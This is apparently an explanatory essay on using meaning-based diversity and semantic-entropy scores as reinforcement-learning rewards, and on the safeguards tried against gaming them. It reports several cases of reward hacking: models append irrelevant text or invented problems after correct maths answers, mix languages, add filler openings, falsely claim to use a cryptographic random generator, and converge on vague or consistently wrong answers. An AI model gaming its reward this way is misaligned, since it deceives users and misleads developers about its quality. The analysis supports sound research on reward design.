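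A normalisation rule is thus a decision about which differences count. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that diversity is meaningful only relative to a context, and that the people using or affected by a model should specify which differences matter. A researcher can apply this by writing the rule before seeing any scores, using it on both models' answers, and reporting results with and without it. If a difference between two models disappears once the program strips the formatting, the researcher should check a sample of the original answers by hand, because the program may have removed only bullet points or may have changed the meaning by removing the strikethrough from a crossed-out dose.

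## What happens when a measure becomes a training reward

The tests with edited answers apply a measure to texts that someone else has chosen. Using the measure as a training reward is a harder test, because training changes the model's answers to increase the reward.

Measures of meaning might seem safe from this kind of gaming. The argument for them has three steps:

1. The score depends on what an answer means and ignores how the model words it.
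2. A model can therefore raise the score only by changing the content of its answers.
3. A change in content is what the developer wanted.

The second step follows from the first. Rewording moves probability between texts in the same meaning class, so it doesn't change the share of each class or any score computed from those shares. But real rewards approximate the true classes with clusters, classifiers or embeddings, and a model can raise its score with wordings that these wrongly treat as different in meaning. The third step doesn't follow from the others, since a model can change its content in many ways that nobody wants.

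Most experiments on these steps use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. The training program scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score, and makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

### A reward for unusual word sequences

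Before testing rewards for variety, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward for quality alone. On NoveltyBench, the number of distinct meanings per prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08, but the share of distinct four-word sequences barely changed, from 93.9% to 92.8%. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B, distinct meanings fell from 2.95 to 2.31 while the share of distinct word sequences rose from 91.7% to 94.6%. A developer who monitored only word sequences would have missed the smaller model's loss of variety and concluded that the larger model's answers had become more varied.

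Li and colleagues then used word sequences as a reward. They multiplied each answer's quality by its 4-gram score, which is the share of its four-word sequences that appear in no other answer in the group. On open-ended prompts, the trained model gave 3.59 distinct meanings per prompt, compared with 2.28 for a model trained on quality alone with the same version of GRPO. Answers with different content usually have different words, so a reward for new words can preserve some variety in content.

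On competition mathematics, where quality was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model exploited the reward. Li and colleagues found that it often switched to another language or added remarks about the problem's difficulty. In their example, the model solves a geometry problem, gives the final answer, and then adds comments on which part was "fuzzy", lessons learned, what similar problems might involve, and the question's difficulty.

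Adding text after the answer can raise the score, because the score is the share of a solution's four-word sequences that appear in no other solution. If 10 of a solution's 40 sequences are unique, it scores 0.25. If the model adds 60 more unique sequences after the answer, the score rises to 70/100, or 0.70. Multiplying the score by correctness doesn't prevent this, because the program that tests correctness checks only the final answer.

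The 4-gram version averaged 22.5% accuracy on a single attempt, below the 23.4% the model reached when Li and colleagues trained it on correctness alone. This gap is small, and three of the four test sets have only 30 problems each, so the added text is better evidence of gaming than the drop in accuracy. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the 4-gram version solved slightly more of them, 54.5% against 53.4%.

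A reward based on embedding distance can still encourage changes in wording alone. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method in which a model answers each prompt under six numbered roles, such as "You are role 1". Part of each answer's reward is its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five answers. MoDA also penalizes answers in the wrong language. Without this penalty, quality dropped in some cases because the model mixed languages. Translating an answer keeps its meaning, so a reward that ignored wording would not have encouraged the model to mix languages.

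### Darling's reward and results

Darling replaces the word score with a classifier trained on people's judgements of whether two answers mean the same. For answer i, the reward is

reward(i) = quality(i) × difference(i)

where difference(i) is the share of the other answers in the group that the classifier labels as different in meaning from answer i, rescaled if necessary to lie between 0 and 1.

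Suppose a patient asks, "How can I remember to take my tablet?" and the model gives four answers. The last column is each answer's reward minus the group's average.

| Answer | Quality | Difference | Reward | Above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Set an alarm on your phone" | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.53 | +0.12 |
| "Use your phone's alarm" | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.53 | +0.12 |
| "Keep the box by your toothbrush" | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
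| "Bananas are yellow" | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.42 |

If quality were the only reward, the two alarm answers would score 0.25 above average and the toothbrush answer 0.05 above. Darling gives the toothbrush answer the highest reward because no other answer makes the same suggestion. The irrelevant answer is just as unusual but gets no reward.

Training Llama-3.1-8B with Darling raised the number of distinct meanings to 5.49, slightly above the untrained model's 5.28. Darling also improved quality, with a length-corrected win rate of 55.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 48.7% for training on quality alone. In that benchmark, a language model compares answers with GPT-4-turbo's.

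Darling's reward accounts for only part of that gap in quality. Standard GRPO also divides each score by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and Darling omits this step. When Li and colleagues omitted it from the quality-only training too, that training's win rate rose to 52.6%, and Darling's lead shrank from 6.5 points to 2.6. The difference term has a much larger effect on variety. Without the division, the number of distinct meanings was 2.28 for quality-only training and 5.49 for Darling.

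The classifier that counts distinct meanings on NoveltyBench is similar to the one in the reward. They are built on different models, but both learned from the same human judgements, and each disagrees with people on more than a fifth of pairs. If both classifiers mistake certain paraphrases for different meanings, a model that learns to write those paraphrases will score better in both training and evaluation. Li and colleagues avoid NoveltyBench's quality score because a model could game it, but a model trained against a similar classifier could game the count of meanings too.

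The mathematics results don't have this weakness, because a program checks the final answers. Li and colleagues drew 256 solutions per problem and estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k solutions is correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(256 − c, k) / C(256, k)

where c is the number of correct solutions and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A problem that the model solves in only two of its 256 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.008 but a pass@128 of 0.75. Pass@128 therefore rewards a model for finding a rare approach that works.

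| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| Correctness | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Correctness × 4-gram score | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Darling | 26.9% | 61.0% |

Darling's higher pass@128 is good evidence that its solutions differed in more than wording, since rewording a failed solution doesn't make its answer correct.

*Forty Shades of Blue* retests Darling on open-ended tasks with Qwen3-8B and measures variety with a classifier trained on labels from an NLI model. Darling raised the model's average variety score from 0.427 to 0.439 with the kind of training prompts that Li and colleagues used, and to 0.477 with a different mix of prompts. Almost two-thirds of the larger gain came from one task, proposing titles and abstracts for future papers, where the quality score fell from 4.25 to 2.33. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell from 62.9%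 to 62.7% with the first set of prompts and to 57.9% with the second.

These gains are smaller than those in the original study. However, the retest used a different model and was meant to show that MoDA works better, so the researchers had less reason to tune Darling carefully. The retest still suggests that the size of Darling's effect depends on the judge, the model and the training prompts.

### Changes of meaning that nobody wanted

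Some of Darling's sample answers contain new content of doubtful value. Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to pick a number between 1 and 100. Before training, it chose 53 four times. After training, it chose 53, 73, 67 and 53, and in three of those four replies it also claimed to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator, which is almost certainly false.

In another example, a user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says that no reasoning is needed. The untrained model answers "Amazon" each time. The trained model names three shops across four replies, repeating one of them, and every reply includes several reasons. Li and colleagues count the different reasons for the repeated shop as meaningful variety. The reasons do differ in meaning, but the user had said they weren't needed.

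Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, found a clearer case. Their method, called DQO, adds a measure of variety to the ordinary reward. For a group of k answers, let L be the table of dot products between their embeddings, each scaled to length 1. The measure is

log det(L + I)

where det is the determinant and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the logarithm from becoming infinitely negative when two answers are identical. The determinant is large when the embeddings point in many different directions.

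They chose it over the average pairwise distance because the average can favour a few widely separated groups. Suppose four answers form two identical pairs whose embeddings point in opposite directions. Their average cosine distance is 1.33, higher than the 1.00 for four answers at right angles to one another. The determinant of L + I is instead higher for the four separate directions, at 16, than for the two pairs, at 5.

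Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment on travel advice. They trained a model to recommend a city and drew 100 recommendations from each version.

| Reward | Most frequent cities | Cities named | Entropy over cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 2 | 0.13 |
| With average pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37 | 4 | 1.11 |
| With determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22 | 11 | 1.52 |

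The determinant produced the greatest variety of cities, but a model could still game it. When Chen and colleagues used it with a reward for correct final answers to train a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model learned to answer the question and then add random or irrelevant text. In one example, it correctly calculated that Gretchen has 110 coins, then started on a multiple-choice question about the sum of powers of five.

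Chen and colleagues tried multiplying the variety term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the answer, so that only relevant variety would count. The model then added text that was superficially related to the prompt. In one answer, it correctly worked out that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to five hours, then invented and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

The gaming stopped when a reward model that scored the whole response replaced the reward for the final answer. This change has a drawback in mathematics, where developers often prefer to check only the final answer because a simple program can do that reliably.

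A perfect test of meaning would not have prevented these additions. "Gretchen has 110 coins" doesn't entail "Gretchen has 110 coins, and Bobby's dog needs a 14-minute walk", so mutual entailment puts them in different classes. Eight answers that give only the correct number of coins have a semantic entropy of 0, but adding a different irrelevant claim to each raises it to ln 8 (about 2.08), the maximum for eight answers. The looser rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies has the same problem, since two answers with different additions don't entail each other in either direction.

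The argument's third step therefore fails even when the first two hold. Keeping only the part of each answer that addresses the question would remove the mention of Bobby's dog, but it could also remove a useful warning.

### Comparing the safeguards

Darling multiplies an answer's quality score by how much the answer differs from the others, so an unusual answer with a quality score of 0 gets no reward. This also reduces the reward for a good answer that is common. If seven of eight mathematical solutions are correct and equivalent, and the eighth is wrong, each correct solution differs from only one of the other seven. Its reward before any rescaling is therefore 1/7, or about 0.14, instead of 1. If all eight are correct and equivalent, they all get 0, the same as a wrong solution.

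Adding the two scores avoids this problem but makes the result depend heavily on their relative weight. If difference has ten times the weight of quality, the banana answer in the tablet example scores 10.0 and the alarm answers score only 7.5. *Forty Shades of Blue* tested weights of 1, 10 and 100. The two larger weights increased variety but reduced accuracy when the model answered under its numbered roles. When only variety was rewarded, accuracy under the roles collapsed. Adding the scores can still work when they are on the same scale. Li and colleagues standardized both scores before adding them and got 5.23 distinct meanings, close to the 5.49 from multiplication.

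MoDA uses a quality gate. Before training, the original model writes five answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. An answer earns the reward for variety only if its quality score is at least

lowest score + α · (highest score − average score)

where α sets how strict the gate is. If the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3. Four of the five original answers would pass, so at this setting the gate blocks answers that are unusually bad for the model but doesn't require good ones. Answers also earn a separate reward for quality.

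A stricter check can cover the reasoning as well as the final answer. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to rewrite worked solutions for use as training data. A program first checks the final answer, then a language model judges whether the reasoning is valid. Only rewrites that pass both checks can earn a reward for variety, based on how much each one adds to the average embedding distance. The judge could catch a faulty derivation, but its instructions determine whether it would reject a correct solution followed by an unrelated one.

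*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison of safeguards. Its method, DIVER, gives a bonus for variety in mathematical solutions, based on word overlap or on the share of formulas that appear in no other solution, neither of which measures meaning. DIVER gives the bonus only to correct solutions, caps its size and reduces its weight during training.

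When Hu and colleagues did not restrict the variety bonus to correct solutions, accuracy fell sharply. Solutions also became much longer, whether the bonus went to all solutions or only to wrong ones, since longer texts have more room for unusual content. A length penalty kept the solutions short but did not restore accuracy. The restriction matters most on hard problems. If all eight solutions are wrong, they get the same correctness score, so only the variety bonus distinguishes them, and the model learns to make more varied mistakes.

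The cap and the falling weight probably have less effect on problems that the model always solves. If all eight solutions are correct, only the bonuses differ. Standard GRPO divides these differences by their standard deviation, which cancels the weight, however small. The cap helps only when several solutions reach it and so receive the same bonus.

Under Hu and colleagues' formula, the reward for a complete solution is its correctness plus a multiple of its variety, so two equally correct solutions can earn different rewards. This conflicts with the proof they offer that the bonus doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. The standard form of the theorem avoids this conflict by requiring the added term to be zero once the solution ends. The restriction to correct solutions is therefore essential, as their experiment showed.

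With all its safeguards in place, DIVER averaged 42.3% accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems in the version based on word overlap and 43.0% in the version based on formulas, compared with 40.7% for a standard form of GRPO. A reward can therefore help training even if it responds to wording, provided that the developer limits what else the model can gain from it. In the mathematics runs with the 4-gram reward, Li and colleagues also gave the reward only for correct solutions, but the model still added text after the answer.

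Penalties for specific tricks stop only the tricks a developer has anticipated. MoDA penalises excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting, such as mentioning the role number. One model, GLM-4-9B, still learned to open its answers with needless phrases such as "As a model", because the reward model gives wordy answers higher scores and the length penalty was too weak. When the researchers removed these openings, GLM-4-9B's quality score on NoveltyBench rose from 2.74 to 3.30. The untrained model had scored 4.14, so the openings explain only about 40% of the loss.

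| Safeguard | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by quality | unusual answers with a quality score near 0 | additions that the quality score ignores |
| A quality gate | answers much worse than the original model's | mediocre answers and additions that the score ignores |
| Counting only correct answers | varied mistakes | irrelevant text around a correct answer |
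| A cap on the bonus | rewards for ever stranger answers | additions that bring an answer up to the cap |
| Penalties for length, language and format | the tricks they name | other tricks |
| A reward model that reads the whole answer | irrelevant additions | answers that suit the reward model's biases |

Of the safeguards described here, Chen and colleagues found that only reading the whole answer stopped irrelevant additions in mathematics, but it fails if the reward for variety is too strong. They lowered the number that multiplies the identity matrix in their formula from 1 to 0.1, which makes the difference in the variety term between two identical answers and two answers whose vectors are at right angles about six times as large. On an instruction-following task, this raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.69 to 0.96, but the quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. On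 GSM8K, with a heavier weight on variety, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 63.5%. All these runs used the reward model, but the language model could gain more reward from variety than it lost from lower quality.

### Rewarding agreement instead of difference

A developer may also want a model to give the same answer every time. Confabulations vary between samples, so training a model to reduce its semantic entropy might make it more accurate, without needing an answer key. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Qingyang Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, training models to minimize the entropy of their answers to unlabelled questions.

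The simplest reward of this kind scores each answer by the fraction of the group's answers that are in its cluster. Suppose six of eight answers to the patient's question say to take the tablet before surgery and two say not to. The six get 0.75 each and the two get 0.25, even if taking the tablet would be dangerous. Training therefore makes yes more likely, so the next group will probably contain more yes answers, and this repeats until nearly every answer is yes.

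Whether accuracy improves depends on how often the model's most common answer is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. It answers 50 easy questions correctly 90% of the time. If it answers the 50 hard questions correctly 60% of the time, its overall accuracy is 75%, and training it to always give its most common answer to each question raises this to 100%. If it answers the hard questions correctly only 40% of the time, the same training lowers its accuracy from 65% to 50%. The hard questions have a semantic entropy of 0.673 in both cases, so the reward is the same whether the training raises or lowers accuracy.

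The training also makes the measure useless for predicting mistakes. In the harmful case, semantic entropy predicts mistakes with an AUROC of 0.77 before training. After training, the model makes its mistakes consistently, so semantic entropy is 0 for every question and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

A KL penalty would slow this process but wouldn't steer it towards correct answers. If the original model gives an answer with probability p, a model that always gives that answer has a KL divergence from the original of at least ln(1/p). This minimum is 0.51 nats when p is 0.6 and 0.92 nats when p is 0.4. The minimum penalty is therefore lowest for the answer the original model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong.

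A model can also reduce its semantic entropy by becoming vague. If the patient asks when to take the tablet, the reply "At the time your surgeon recommends" is easy to repeat and hard to contradict, but it gives the patient no useful information. Replacing a specific answer with a vague one changes the meaning as well as the wording, so better clustering wouldn't prevent this.

Clustering mistakes give the model another way to raise its reward. If a method wrongly puts paraphrases in separate clusters, the model can lower the entropy to 0 by learning to repeat one stock sentence, without changing its advice. This does little harm to the patient, but a developer might mistake the lower entropy for greater certainty.

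Darling, DQO, MoDA and DIVER all reward differences between answers, so their results are only indirect evidence of how often rewards for agreement cause such problems. Answers can become uniform even without a reward for agreement. The comparison version of the travel model, which was rewarded only for quality, recommended Tokyo 97 times in 100. That is a loss of useful variety for an open-ended request, although no individual recommendation is wrong.

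In mathematics, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with a reward for correctness alone. On OlympiadBench (675 problems), its pass@1 rose from 41.3% to 51.8%, but its pass@128 fell from 73.8% to 71.6%. The model became more reliable but lost some solutions that it had previously found on rare attempts. On the other three test sets, pass@128 rose. A reward for agreement lacks the check on correctness that made those gains possible, and it directly discourages rare answers, including correct ones.

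Semantic entropy can play a smaller part in training, as in SEED-GRPO, a method Li and colleagues mention that gives less weight to mathematical solutions about which the model is uncertain. If correctness still determines which solutions become more likely, repeating a wrong answer does not increase the reward. A developer who has no answer key for most questions can still write answers for a small sample and measure accuracy on that sample throughout training. In the harmful example, this check would show accuracy falling from 65% to 50% while the reward kept rising.
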